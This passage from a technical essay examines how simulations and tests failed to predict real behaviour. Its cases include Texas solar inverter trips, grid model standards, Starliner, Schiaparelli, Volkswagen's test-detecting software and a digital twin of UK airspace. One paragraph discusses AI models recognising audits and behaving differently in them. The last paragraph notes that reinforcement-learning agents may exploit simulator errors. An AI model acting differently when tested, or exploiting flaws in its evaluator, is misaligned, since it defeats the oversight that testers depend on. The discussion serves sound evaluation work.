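Of the 18 affected solar plants, 16 had standard library models in ERCOT's positive-sequence studies, which combine the three phases into one. If the voltage on one phase falls to 0.4 per unit and the other two stay at 1, a positive-sequence program represents all three as a single voltage of 0.8. Averaging over time also hides short peaks. A 2-millisecond peak of 1.35 per unit trips an inverter with a limit of 1.3 but raises the average (root-mean-square) voltage over that cycle to only about 1.1.

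Electromagnetic transient (EMT) models, which follow the full waveform, can represent most of these trips. The table combines NERC and Texas RE's figures for the solar power lost with their assessment of the two kinds of simulation:

| Cause | Solar power lost | Positive-sequence | EMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of track of the phase angle | 389 MW | No | Yes |
| Short voltage peaks at inverters | 269 MW | No | Yes |
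| Pause at low voltage, then slow recovery | 153 MW | Not assessed | Not assessed |
| Short voltage peaks at feeder relays | 147 MW | No | Yes |
| Low frequency measured by inverters | 48 MW | No | Yes |
| Low frequency measured by a feeder relay | 21 MW | No | No |
| Unknown or not analysed | 85 MW | – | – |

By this assessment, 79% of the lost solar power came from causes that a positive-sequence study cannot represent accurately. That share may be too high. NERC and Texas RE attribute the trips in the first row to a 10-degree shift in phase angle, and they say that a positive-sequence study can represent trips triggered by a phase-angle jump. Without that row, the share is 44%.

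A more detailed type of simulation is not enough by itself. ERCOT had EMT models for 15 of the 18 solar plants but had not validated them. When it tested both types of model with high voltages and phase-angle jumps, several plants that had tripped in reality did not trip. The models appeared to lack the thresholds, timers and built-in logic that had shut down the real inverters.

A model that omits an inverter's trip logic cannot reproduce the trip, however accurate the rest of the model is. Suppose the real inverter's software sets the current to zero when the phase angle jumps by 10 degrees. A model without this rule keeps calculating a current from the voltage, so the simulated inverter would stay connected even if planners simulated thousands of faults or used a time step a hundred times smaller.

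#### What investigators could find out

Investigators need recordings of the voltage at an inverter's terminals to reconstruct why it tripped. Only one plant could supply them for inverters that had tripped. The inverters could record such data, but by default they did not save it for events the manufacturers classified as minor. At another plant, the cause of the loss remained unknown because of a lack of data.

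Most owners did not know that their plants had behaved abnormally until somebody asked them. Several told the investigators that their plants had "operated as designed", and the vast majority planned no changes.

A second large disturbance near Odessa followed in 2022. Figures from ERCOT (2022) for inverters from the same three manufacturers add up to a loss of 1,710 megawatts, compared with 1,088 in the 2021 event. This shows that the problem remained a year later, but not that the inverters had become more sensitive, because the amount of solar power in Texas had also grown. Only 7 of 14 plants provided the high-resolution recordings that ERCOT required.

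### Settings in the field and in the models

Investigations of disturbances reveal model errors only at plants that a fault happened to affect. In June 2024, NERC sent a survey to the owners of all registered inverter-based resources. So few had replied by September that it extended the deadline by two months. For 150 plants, it then compared the settings that owners reported from the field with the owners' model files and with the model that planners use for the whole interconnected grid. NERC published these rates of agreement in April 2025:

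| Setting | Field and owner's file | Owner's file and grid-wide model | Field and grid-wide model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency response on or off | 87% | 84% | 87% |
| Strength of response to high frequency (down-droop gain) | 40% | 45% | 30% |
| Strength of response to low frequency (up-droop gain) | 41% | 70% | 46% |
| Frequency below which the plant responds | 42% | 68% | 35% |
| Frequency above which the plant responds | 40% | 70% | 33% |
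| Low voltage at which ride-through mode starts | 38% | 69% | 27% |
| High voltage at which ride-through mode starts | 52% | 66% | 37% |

The agreement on whether frequency response is on or off is weak evidence that the lists match, because a setting with only two values can often agree by chance. If each list showed it on at 90% of plants, the lists would agree for about 82% of plants even if the plants were paired at random.

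For most settings, more of the disagreement arises before owners send planners their files than afterwards. For the low-voltage threshold, 62% of owners' files disagreed with the settings the same owners reported from the field, while 31% disagreed with the grid-wide model. Even if planners copied every file perfectly, they would still have the wrong threshold for most plants. For the down-droop gain, agreement fell sharply at both steps.

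The two voltage thresholds mark where an inverter enters ride-through mode, in which it changes the current it injects. A model with the wrong threshold can therefore get the current and the nearby voltage wrong even if nothing trips. Although NERC discusses these thresholds under the heading of inverter trip settings, the comparison does not include the thresholds at which inverters disconnect. The 27% and 37% figures therefore do not estimate how many models would trip at the right voltage.

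NERC asked owners whether they had based their protection settings on what the inverter can withstand, and 66% of the settings were more restrictive than that. Many plants may therefore disconnect during faults that their equipment could have survived. This is a problem with the plants rather than the models, since a model with the same restrictive setting would correctly predict that the plant disconnects.

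Owners reported the survey's field settings themselves, and some relied entirely on manufacturers or consultants to fill in the form. The percentages count matches, so a tiny difference lowers them as much as a dangerous one. Some mismatches may come from different units, because engineers can write the same setting as a droop of 5% or a gain of 20. The survey may also understate the problem, because owners who could not find their settings are less likely to be among the 150 plants, and their models may be worse.

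Planners could catch some of these mismatches before using a model. *Odessa Disturbance Follow-Up* (2021), from NERC's working group on inverter performance, warned that planners who skip quality checks run studies with models "fraught with errors". It also noted that the standard timetable for connecting a new plant is too short for adequate EMT studies.

### A wrong model or a broken rule

A plant can behave differently from its model because the model is wrong or because the plant does not comply with the rules. Planners often model the required behaviour, so non-compliance can look like a modelling error.

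Suppose the planners' model has a plant absorb 50 megavars of reactive power when the voltage is high, which helps to bring the voltage down. During a disturbance, the plant absorbs only 10. Engineers can rerun the simulation with the plant's recorded output in place of the modelled output. If the simulated voltages now match the recordings, the model of the surrounding grid was adequate and the error lies at the plant. The engineers can then check the plant's settings and obligations:

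| Settings call for | Rules require | Explanation | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 megavars | 10 | The model was wrong | Correct the model |
| 10 megavars | 50 | The owner broke the rule | Change the settings |
| 50 megavars | 50 | The equipment malfunctioned | Repair the equipment |

In all three cases, the safety result from the simulation did not hold on the real grid. Correcting only the model can leave the grid unsafe. If the rules require 50 megavars of support and the grid has only 10, changing the model to 10 will make later simulations more accurate, but the grid will still be 40 megavars short.

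The 1996 study included the McNary malfunction as a model input, so the malfunction cannot explain why the simulated swings died out, and the model of the rest of the grid was also wrong. At Odessa, the models were wrong, but it is less clear that the plants had broken any rule. A NERC standard defined a range of voltages and frequencies within which protection should not trip a plant. Owners had to document that their settings complied, and NERC and Texas RE note that auditors checked the documents rather than the plants' performance.

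Some plants tripped while the voltage at their grid connection stayed within the permitted range. Their inverters had reacted to the voltage at their own terminals, which can differ from the voltage at the grid connection, and to peaks lasting only a few milliseconds. The standard did not cover trips caused by an inverter losing track of the phase angle. An owner could therefore pass an audit with a plant that disconnected during ordinary faults. NERC and Texas RE attribute the performance problems mainly to missing or unclear requirements.

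#### The Iberian blackout

A blackout hit mainland Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, published the final report of a 49-member expert panel in March 2026. The panel found that several factors combined to cause the blackout: oscillations, gaps in the control of voltage and reactive power, different practices for regulating voltage, rapid reductions in output, and power stations that disconnected in Spain. Together these made voltage rise quickly and set off a cascade of further disconnections.

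A power station that absorbs reactive power holds the voltage down. When it disconnects, the voltage rises and can trip the next station, so the disconnections can cascade. To reproduce this, a simulation has to include each station's voltage support and trip settings. If it overstates the support, the simulated voltage may never get high enough to trip the first station.

ENTSO-E's summary of the findings does not separate these causes into wrong models and broken rules. A gap in voltage control, for example, could mean that a station did not do what the rules required, or that the rules required too little. The list of causes therefore does not show whether better models would have predicted the blackout. ENTSO-E also calls the blackout the first event of its kind. If so, comparing models with earlier disturbances would have given planners little evidence about this one, even if the models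 had matched every recording.

### The 2026 standards and the two-year interval

In February 2026, FERC approved two standards that require more comparison between models and reality. MOD-026-2 covers models of individual plants and distinguishes model verification from model validation. MOD-033-3 covers the model of the whole grid. It requires each planning coordinator, the organisation that maintains the model for an area, to compare simulated and actual behaviour at least once every 24 months, both for steady power flows and for the dynamic response to a local event. Grid operators must supply the recordings for these comparisons.

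#### Plants without a manufacturer's model

MOD-026-2 requires owners of registered inverter-based resources to provide electromagnetic transient (EMT) models. Owners of plants that entered service before the standard took effect are exempt if the manufacturer no longer supports such a model, but they must document this. Six US grid operators, including ERCOT, objected, arguing that planners know less about these plants than the owners do and that positive-sequence models are inadequate for grids with many inverters.

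NERC replied that an owner without a manufacturer's model would have to build one from tests that deliberately stress the plant, which could endanger the grid. Planners could instead use a generic EMT model with values from similar plants. FERC accepted this argument and expected the exemption to affect few plants.

The concern about deliberate stress tests is reasonable, but Odessa suggests that a generic model is a poor substitute. The Odessa models left out logic specific to each manufacturer, and a generic model probably would too. One of the three manufacturers whose inverters reduced output there had already stopped making large inverters. If it no longer supports its models, the exemption could apply to the kind of plant whose behaviour planners failed to predict.

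#### Software that changes between comparisons

A two-year interval is reasonable for lines and transformers, which change slowly and usually with the planners' knowledge. It is less suitable for customers' demand, which changes with the season. A comparison in January would provide little information about the air conditioners and irrigation pumps that mattered in August 1996.

Comparisons every two years are too infrequent to be the main safeguard for inverter software. If an update changes a plant's settings at a random time, the next comparison is on average a year away and may be almost two. That comparison may also miss the plant, because a local event disturbs only the plants near it. Suppose an area has 200 plants and each comparison uses a fault that affects ten of them. Covering them all would take 40 years, even if no plant appeared twice. A mild fault would also leave most of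 the trip logic untested.

MOD-026-2 partly fills this gap by requiring a new model within 180 days of a change, but only if the owner knows about the change. In its May 2025 alert, NERC urged owners to make sure that firmware updates do not reset control settings to factory defaults, and to check that the model matches any planned change before they make it. Owners face no penalty for ignoring these recommendations, and the survey had just shown that many of them did not have their plants' settings readily available.

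Planners may compare their models with recordings more often than the standard requires, for instance after every fault that causes an unexpected loss of power, but this takes staff and data. When NERC and Texas RE published their report four months after the Odessa fault, ERCOT had not had time to check whether the models of the affected plants reproduced the fault.

Comparing a plant's installed settings with its model after every software update would be quicker than waiting for a fault. It would have caught many of the mismatches in the survey, but not the missing trip logic at Odessa, because the model had no way to represent that logic.

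### Disturbances that went as predicted

NERC chose its ten disturbances because many plants had unexpectedly reduced their output, so the list excludes faults that plants rode through as planned. Planning had predicted none of the ten, but estimating how often planning studies are wrong would also require the number of comparable faults in which nothing unexpected happened.

Selection also keeps most false alarms out of disturbance reports. If a simulation predicts that a plant will trip but the plant rides through the real fault, there is no loss of power to investigate. The reports therefore consist almost entirely of failures that simulations did not predict. They are good evidence that serious model errors exist, and of what those errors are, but not of how common they are.

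Routine comparisons give a more balanced picture. WECC, which oversees reliability on the western grid, studied a little-noticed event from 2013. Operators had rated the risk of poorly damped oscillations as low before the event, and the measurements confirmed this. The main north–south oscillation was at 0.24 hertz, close to the frequency of the 1996 swings, but each swing was about half as large as the previous one. However, a "low risk" rating is easy to meet, so this result is weak evidence of how the model would perform on a more heavily loaded grid.

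Comparing models with a real disturbance can reveal errors even when the disturbance does little harm. WECC studied one such event from 2014 and found that an automatic protection scheme at Kemano, in British Columbia, had reacted to a power swing caused by another protection scheme. Planners had no dynamic model of the Kemano scheme, so they could not have simulated the interaction. The study also found that models of certain generator voltage controls were missing, as the 2012 and 2013 studies had already reported.

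Even within one disturbance, the reports concentrate on failures. At Odessa, about three-quarters of the solar output continued, and a model that predicted no trips was right about those plants, though some may have been too far from the fault to have their ride-through tested. The investigators examined in detail only plants that lost more than 10 megawatts, so their report does not show how many models correctly predicted that a plant would survive a severe voltage dip.

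Selection can also make the record look too good, because some failures never enter it. In 2021, no standard required owners to analyse or report most unexpected reductions in output, and many owners had not noticed them. When a plant trips alone, the only trace may be a fault code in its inverters.

To estimate an error rate, planners would have to decide which faults to include before they know how the plants responded. They could, for example, compare the model with the recording whenever the voltage at a plant falls below 0.8 per unit, whether or not the plant trips. Comparisons under MOD-033-3 could contribute to this estimate because they are made on a schedule rather than in response to a failure, but only if planners choose each event before seeing how well the model reproduces it.

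## Investigations of systems that passed their tests and failed in use

Investigations of failed spacecraft and cars, like reports on grid disturbances, can show that a certain kind of fault got past a certain kind of test, but not how often this happens.

Claims about what a better test would have found are less certain than the account of the failure itself. They are strongest when someone has since run that test and found the fault. Otherwise they depend on the judgement of engineers who already know what went wrong.

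### Starliner: a mission tested in segments

In December 2019, Boeing launched its uncrewed Starliner capsule towards the International Space Station. About half an hour after lift-off, the capsule had to fire its engines to reach a stable orbit, and its software timed this burn with a clock that counted from launch. The capsule had copied the time from its Atlas V rocket nearly 11 hours before launch, but the rocket sets the correct time only in the final countdown, as NASA explained in March 2020. After separation, the clock indicated that the time for the burn had long passed, so the software skipped it. Controllers in Houston commanded the burn themselves, but the capsule used so much fuel in the process that it could no longer dock.

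Boeing and the rocket's operator, United Launch Alliance, had simulated the launch together, but they ended the simulations when the capsule separated from the rocket. In Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems*, Boeing's programme manager John Mulholland says running the simulation a few minutes longer, through the first burn, would have exposed the error. Boeing had divided the mission into segments because a single run from launch to docking takes more than 25 hours.

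Testing in segments can leave the transitions between them unchecked. One test might show that the capsule separates correctly, and another that it makes the burn if its clock is right. Both results can be true even if the clock is wrong at separation, because neither test checks that the first segment ends in the state the second assumes.

During the flight, engineers searched the rest of the code and found a second error. Before re-entry, the capsule drops its service module, which then fires its thrusters to move away. The module's propulsion controller needs one map of thrusters and valves while the module is attached and another after it separates, but Boeing had included only the first. With the wrong map, the module could have struck the capsule and damaged its heat shield.

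Boeing had tested this sequence with an emulator of the propulsion controller because the real controller was in New Mexico for thruster firings. The emulator did not have the correct map either, so the test did not reveal the error. By the time of the flight, the real controller was back in the laboratory. Engineers repeated the sequence with it, found the error that the emulator test had missed, and sent a correction to the spacecraft before re-entry.

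An end-to-end test would have exposed the clock error, but with the same emulator it would probably have missed the error in the thruster map. The third problem was that Starliner had trouble locking onto its relay satellites 37 times, 36 of them over northern Europe and Russia. The review team traced this to radio interference, so even a longer simulation could have reproduced the problem only if it included that interference.

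NASA said in its first statement on the investigation that both software defects could have been detected before launch and that intervention from the ground prevented the loss of the spacecraft (reprinted in Orbiter.ch Space News' *NASA Shares Initial Findings from Boeing Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation*, 2020). The reviewers counted 49 gaps in Boeing's software testing, according to GeekWire. NASASpaceflight's *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation* (2020) reports that 21 of their 80 final recommendations concerned testing and simulation, including an end-to-end test before every flight. NASA also wanted emulators similar enough to the flight hardware to reveal such defects.

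Boeing rehearsed the full mission before Starliner's second uncrewed flight, and its new programme manager was "very confident in the software", according to Space Daily's *Starliner completes full space station mission simulation*. But on the first flight with astronauts, in June 2024, five thrusters shut off as Starliner approached the station, and for a time it could not move forward. Four recovered, and the capsule docked. SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026) lists the most probable causes: some of the oxidiser turned to vapour, a Teflon valve part deformed and restricted the flow, and the guidance software's firing commands put heavy demands on the thrusters. An end-to-end software test can't reveal this problem if its simulated thrusters work perfectly on every command.

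In this case NASA had some of the evidence beforehand. The Space Review's *We failed them* reports that tests before the 2019 flight had shown the thrusters might get hotter than their qualification allowed. Thrusters then failed on both uncrewed flights, and NASA accepted the risk for the crewed one. The NASA inspector general's *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* adds that NASA did not use its contractual right to see training data from Boeing's flight simulator, so it never fully analysed the failures that occurred there.

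### Schiaparelli: a parachute that behaved unlike its model

The European Space Agency's Schiaparelli module, built to practise landing on Mars, crashed there on October 19, 2016. Engineers had tested the landing by running a simulator of the whole descent many times under randomly varied conditions. They also had a test bench with real electronics. Tolker-Nielsen (2017), in *ExoMars 2016*, reports the inquiry board's findings.

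The parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, as predicted, but the module then swung faster than its rotation sensor could measure. The sensor flagged that it had reached its limit. While the flag was up, the navigation software assumed that the module was turning steadily at the sensor's maximum rate, although it was swinging back and forth about 2.5 times a second. The software's estimate of the module's orientation was therefore wrong by about 165 degrees, as if the module were almost upside down.

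The orientation error then produced a false altitude. The radar measured the distance r to the ground along the module's axis, and the software converted it to an altitude h:

h = r · cos θ

Here θ is the estimated angle between the axis and the vertical. When the module hangs straight down, θ is zero and the altitude equals the radar distance. When θ is 165 degrees, a radar distance of 4 kilometres gives an altitude of about −3.9 kilometres.

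The software detected that the radar and its own estimates disagreed, but its designers had assumed any disagreement would come from a radar fault. Because the module could not land without the radar, they had programmed the software to use the radar readings anyway after five seconds, and it combined them with the wrong orientation. The resulting negative altitude met the condition for releasing the parachute and then the condition for switching off the landing engines, which had fired for only three seconds. The module fell from about 3.7 kilometres and hit the ground at roughly 150 metres per second.

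Like the runtime monitors described earlier, this check needed a fallback that did not rely on the faulty estimate. The board recommended simple plausibility tests, such as rejecting a negative altitude or a drop of 3.7 kilometres in one second. It believed the module could still have landed after the orientation error, but nobody has demonstrated this.

#### Why the simulations did not contain the failure

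At supersonic speeds, the open area of a parachute can pulse, which makes the pull on the module vary sharply. The parachute model left out these pulses, so randomly varying its other parameters could not produce them. The board concluded that the pulses alone could explain the fast swinging. The model also assumed that the parachute's position as it began to inflate depended on the module's orientation, but NASA's experience contradicted this assumption.

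After the crash, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory simulated the descent with its own, more detailed parachute model, and a significant number of runs exceeded the sensor's limit. Wind-tunnel tests and earlier NASA flights also indicated that such motion should be expected. Specialists therefore knew about the physics that Schiaparelli's simulator lacked. The project had cancelled a high-altitude drop test, but that test would not have revealed the problem because it would have been subsonic.

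One of the original simulation runs was a partial warning, as it showed that the module could rotate faster than 150 degrees per second. The engineers did not investigate how much worse the motion could become if several unfavourable conditions coincided. They expected the rotation to stay below the sensor's limit, so they did not plan for faster rotation.

Second, the engineers believed that the sensor's flag lasted 15 milliseconds, but nobody had measured this when the sensor arrived or tested the sensor above its limit afterwards. If the maximum rate were 200 degrees per second, for example, the steady-rotation calculation would add at most about 3 degrees of error in 15 milliseconds and would need about 0.8 seconds to reach an error of 165 degrees.

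The test bench could not reveal the long delay. It included a version of the real sensor, but only to check its wiring and the direction of its signals. Engineers could not feed simulated motion into the sensor and see how the navigation software responded to its output. For simulations, they used a mathematical model of the sensor that the main contractor had written. The board thought the sensor's supplier should have written the model or at least validated it.

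According to the board, Schiaparelli would probably have landed safely if the flag had lasted only 15 milliseconds, and the other weaknesses might never have been found. The parachute model would have been just as wrong, but engineers could easily have taken the landing as confirmation of their simulations.

### Volkswagen: a car that recognised the test

The bounds, statistical tests and paired trials in the earlier sections assume that the controller follows the same rules in the test as in use, but the controllers in Volkswagen's diesel cars followed different rules in each.

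Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, measured the nitrogen oxides from three diesel cars on roads in California. Two of the cars also went through the official test cycle on a bench, where a car drives on rollers through a set sequence of speeds. The US limit was 0.043 grams per kilometre:

| Car | Bench | Road, compared with the limit | Road, compared with the bench |
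|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.022 g/km | 15–35 times | 29–68 times |
| B | 0.016 g/km | 5–20 times | 13–54 times |
| C | Not tested | At or below the limit, but about 10 times on hilly rural roads | – |

Neither measurement error nor cold engines can explain these differences. When the researchers tested car B on the bench, their portable instrument measured 0.015 grams per kilometre and the laboratory equipment measured 0.018. Cold starts usually raise emissions, but the bench test included one, while the road tests began with warm engines.

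The road measurements still did not identify the cause of the high emissions. On a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, car B's emissions averaged six times the limit, but they stayed below it on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h. Hills and changes of speed could therefore have caused at least part of the excess. Car C's results on hills also show that high emissions on the road are not enough to prove that a car detects tests. Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to the three cars.

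The two cars with the highest emissions were Volkswagens (WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles*, 2015). US and California regulators demanded an explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its cars had a second calibration intended to run only during certification tests (DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*). The software detected when a car was being tested for emissions and turned the emission controls fully on only then. In normal driving, emissions were up to 40 times the standard, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

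The bench was realistic in most respects, since it used the actual car, engine and exhaust system. More accurate instruments or thousands of repeated runs would have given the same misleading result, because the software used one control rule during tests and a different one on the road. Even a perfect model of the engine would not have helped if engineers had run it with the test calibration. A more realistic driving pattern could have exposed the difference, but only if the software did not recognise it as a test.

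Bishop's *On-Road NOx Emissions Evaluation of the Repair Effectiveness for Recalled Volkswagen Group* found that on-road nitrogen oxide emissions per unit of fuel fell by 83% after a recall, and by 91% among fully repaired vehicles. Most of the excess emissions were therefore avoidable in real driving.

AI models used as controllers or agents may also distinguish tests from real use, even if nobody programmed them to. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists audits before deployment among the ways to oversee advanced AI systems, along with monitoring them in use and investigating incidents. If a model can recognise such an audit, testers can't assume that its good behaviour there will carry over to real use. But a model may notice a test without acting differently, and it might suspect a test just as often in real use. Testers could give a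 model the same tasks with and without signs of a test, and also compare its behaviour in tests with records of real use. If the signs change its behaviour, the test results are a poor guide to deployment. If they don't, that is evidence that the results will carry over for the tasks and signs compared, but the model may still respond to signs that the testers did not think of.

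## What fidelity evidence a safety case can rest on

Starliner and Schiaparelli passed tests that left out what later went wrong, and Volkswagen's cars passed a test that their software detected. A safety case makes such problems easier to find, because engineers have to write down what each result shows and what they assume in relying on it.

### The parts of the argument

Suppose engineers claim that the village's voltage never exceeds 1.05 per unit. Their evidence is that the highest voltage in 10,000 simulated days was 1.03. They argue that the real voltage never differs from the simulated one by more than 0.02. They also list their doubts, such as an inverter that responds more slowly than its model, or a kind of weather missing from the simulated days. Safety engineers call a doubt a "defeater" if it would invalidate the argument if true.

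The reasoning also needs its own evidence. By simulating another 10,000 days, engineers would learn more about the simulated peak but nothing about the 0.02. A case that relies on simulation therefore needs one branch about what the simulator predicts and another about how far the real system can depart from that prediction. In a weak case, the second branch is only a statement that the simulator is "high-fidelity".

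### What a fidelity claim has to name

A claim that a simulator is faithful can be tested only if it specifies which output to compare, under what conditions, and how large a difference would disprove it. Eckhart and colleagues recommend measuring fidelity against a referent, a written description of what engineers know about the real system, because engineers never have a complete view of the system itself.

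A fidelity claim is testable if it specifies a property, an operating range and a tolerated error. For the village, the claim could be that the simulated voltage at each of five meters stays within 0.01 per unit of the real voltage while the houses draw 50 to 300 kilowatts and the panels produce up to 500 kilowatts. A single difference of 0.012 per unit in that range would refute the claim. Engineers who also rely on the simulation for frequency or short circuits need separate claims for those.

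How much simulation error a safety case can tolerate depends on the safety margin. For some properties, average voltage error is the wrong measure. An error of 0.001 can change whether a protective switch trips when the voltage is near the switch's threshold, while an error of 0.05 far from the threshold has no effect.

Khedr, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A System-of-Systems Case Study for the Verification of Composed Digital Twins*, wrote fidelity claims in this form for a greenhouse in which each plant pot has a digital twin. One claim is that

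|modelled moisture − real moisture| ≤ ε

and the model of the surroundings applies only between −10 and 50 °C. Each claim comes with the kind of evidence it needs. A proof can establish that the modelled moisture always stays between 0 and 100%, but this would also be true of a model that was completely wrong about the soil. To bound the error, Khedr and colleagues call for calibration and a comparison with recordings from a real pot. They give no value for ε, so their work is a template for a fidelity claim rather than evidence for one. Even the proofs had gaps. For the main part of the pot model, the tool left nearly half of 49 conditions unchecked because they depended on values that the program reads from outside while it runs.

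### What existing rules require

Vehicle regulators have written some of the most detailed rules on using simulation as safety evidence. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) lets manufacturers use simulation to help show that a fully automated vehicle is safe, provided they first establish that the simulation is credible. They must list the scenarios used for validation, choose measures for comparing simulated and real results, and justify the difference they tolerate. The regulation sets no numerical limits. The approval authority assesses the manufacturer's documents, and the outcome determines the uses for which the simulation counts as evidence. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added rules for automated valet parking in March 2026 but left these credibility requirements unchanged.

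The UN's vehicle-rules forum adopted worldwide rules for driverless systems on June 24, 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists the two parallel texts as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Manufacturers must submit a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that the draft requires them to show that their track and road tests are credible, as well as their simulations. That is a sensible addition because physical tests can also mislead, as Volkswagen's emissions tests did.

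Outside the car industry, the best-known credibility standards are NASA-STD-7009 (now 7009B) and ASME's V&V 40, published in 2018 for computer models of medical devices. *SEAL-DT* (Varlamis, Zindros and colleagues, 2026) notes that both tie a model's credibility to its intended use, validation, uncertainty and the origin of its input data.

#### Validation data

The EU regulation requires manufacturers to show that their validation data cover the functions they simulate, and to document how they calibrated the model. It doesn't expressly require them to use different data for calibration and validation. A manufacturer could calibrate a model on a hundred recorded drives, validate it on the same hundred and document both steps correctly, although an assessor could object.

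The regulation also calls for enough validation scenarios to ensure that the simulation will "perform in the same manner" in scenarios outside them. No finite set of comparisons can establish that. V&V 40 is better on this point because it treats the validation's relevance to the intended use as a separate question. *Predictive Capability Maturity Quantification using Bayesian Network* (Lin and Dinh, 2020) gives an example from nuclear safety, where engineers may have to judge a simulation of a kilometre-scale flood by experiments in a centimetre-scale tank. Good agreement between the simulation and the experiments then only weakly supports the prediction about the flood.

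Manufacturers may validate the parts of a simulation, the whole, or both. Validating only the parts is risky because errors acceptable in each part can add up to an unacceptable error in the whole, as *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (Barbedienne, Lanugue et al., 2026) points out. The paper found that none of the five frameworks it reviewed, including NASA's and the EU's, has a systematic method for this problem.

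#### Uncertainty and consequences

Under the EU regulation, manufacturers estimate the uncertainty in the simulation's inputs, parameters and structure, work out its effect on the results, and add a safety margin to match. If a simulated car stops 0.4 metres short of a pedestrian and the uncertainty is 0.5 metres, the run is not enough to show that the real car would stop in time. Uncertainty about structure is the hardest to estimate. The regulation suggests comparing different modelling approaches, but this can't reveal an effect they all leave out.

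According to rFpro's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, the draft UN text similarly required manufacturers to document sources of uncertainty and estimates of numerical error, and to explain any discrepancy between simulated and real results. rFpro sells driving simulation software, so it has an interest in presenting simulation as essential.

Both the EU regulation and V&V 40 require stronger evidence when a wrong result could cause more harm and when the decision depends more on the simulation. The EU regulation uses these two factors to determine whether a model needs a full credibility assessment, needs one only if the assessor decides so, or needs none. Lin and Dinh also consider the margin between the predicted load and what a reactor structure can withstand. A rough simulation may be adequate if the margin is large, but the evidence has to be much stronger if the load could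 come close to the structure's capacity, because a small error could then change the decision.

#### Versions and independent checks

Manufacturers in the EU must store every version of a simulation used for certification and be able to trace each result to the version and set-up that produced it. NASA's standard is stricter in one respect, because engineers must review its requirements again after every modification. Barbedienne and colleagues consider this suitable mainly for models on which a lot depends.

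A digital twin that updates itself with live data doesn't fit either approach well, because it has already changed by the time engineers have validated it. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) reports that US and European aviation regulators regard such real-time learning as incompatible with current certification.

Barbedienne and colleagues' most serious criticism is that the frameworks rely largely on what developers report about their own models. An EU approval authority may run physical tests to check a simulation, but doesn't have to. The regulation does require manufacturers to report every year on how their vehicles perform in use, and to show that this performance is consistent with the safety assessment made before sale. These reports can reveal a bad simulation, but only after the vehicles are on the road.

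### The digital twin of UK airspace

One of the most complete public fidelity arguments comes from air traffic control. Project Bluebird is a partnership between NATS, the UK's main air traffic control provider, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. It has built a digital twin of the airspace that the London Area Control Centre manages between 19,500 and 66,000 feet, and AI agents learn to direct simulated aircraft in it. Keane and colleagues describe an assurance case for the twin. An assurance case has the same structure as a safety case but need not be about safety.

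The top claim is that the twin has "sufficient fidelity and accuracy for its intended uses". The case then defines the airspace, the twin and the use, which is to predict what aircraft would do if an agent gave them certain instructions. Flights by military aircraft and emergencies are outside its scope. Eleven further claims support the top one:

| Part of the twin | Claims |
|---|---|
| Recorded data | They are relevant and detailed enough; they are of good enough quality |
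| Virtual airspace | It represents the real data accurately; it replays recorded flights accurately; it generates realistic artificial traffic |
| Flight prediction | It matches the training college's simulator; its average predictions match real flights; it captures how much real flights vary |
| AI agents | The connection to the twin preserves accuracy; the twin can measure their performance; they can explain their plans |

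To help locate errors, the team compares the replayed flights with the recorded data, and the predictions with the replayed flights. For example, the twin treats an instruction to fly at or above a certain speed as an instruction to fly at exactly that speed. An error from this simplification already appears in the replay, so the team won't mistake it for an error in the prediction model.

#### Evidence from real flights

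In *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*, Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026) report results for two parts of the case. For the first, they generated descents of Boeing 737-800s and compared how long these took with the times of real flights kept out of the training data. At any given time, the share of aircraft that had reached the bottom of their descent differed by at most about 16 percentage points between the two sets. The generated times would have to shift by 31.8 seconds on average to match the real ones.

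Keane and colleagues set no threshold at which this comparison would fail, so the results show how close the twin is to real flights but not whether it is close enough.

The threshold for average predictions is to do better than BADA, the standard industry model. The twin's average error in the rate of descent was 566 feet per minute, compared with 1,009 for BADA. This is a clear improvement, but it isn't tied to any safety property. If an error that large persisted, in less than two minutes the predicted altitude would be off by 1,000 feet, the usual minimum vertical distance between aircraft. The test also used flights from the week beginning July 1, 2019, and the training data came from July to September 2019, so the model may have been trained on some of the test flights.

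#### Evidence from the training college

The second part concerns 31 exercises from the college where NATS trains its controllers. Trainees had done each exercise 32 times on the college's simulator. Pepper and colleagues repeated these runs in the twin with the same instructions and compared the aircraft's positions every six seconds. In every exercise, the average error was below 500 feet vertically and 2.5 nautical miles horizontally. The college's instructors had suggested these limits because smaller errors would hardly affect the conflicts between aircraft.

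The reference here is another simulator, which is appropriate for the claim that AI agents face the same exercises as human trainees, but the result is not evidence about real aircraft. The average error is also a lenient measure, because an aircraft that was 10 miles off for a tenth of an exercise and otherwise exactly right would average only one mile. Keane and colleagues' case calls for the largest error along each flight, which would reveal such a deviation.

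#### The agents trained in the twin

Keane and colleagues don't yet say that the twin meets the case's top claim, and describe the case as a map of the evidence they still have to produce. The case covers the twin, not the safety of the agents. They assume that engineers can assess the two separately, but acknowledge that unexpected behaviour could arise when an agent and the twin interact.

Experience with learned controllers gives reason to doubt this assumption, because reinforcement learning can lead an agent to situations where the simulator's errors work in its favour. The recorded flights all followed instructions from human controllers, so they contain few examples of the unusual instructions that an agent might learn to give. The twin could match every recorded flight and still be wrong about the effects of those instructions.

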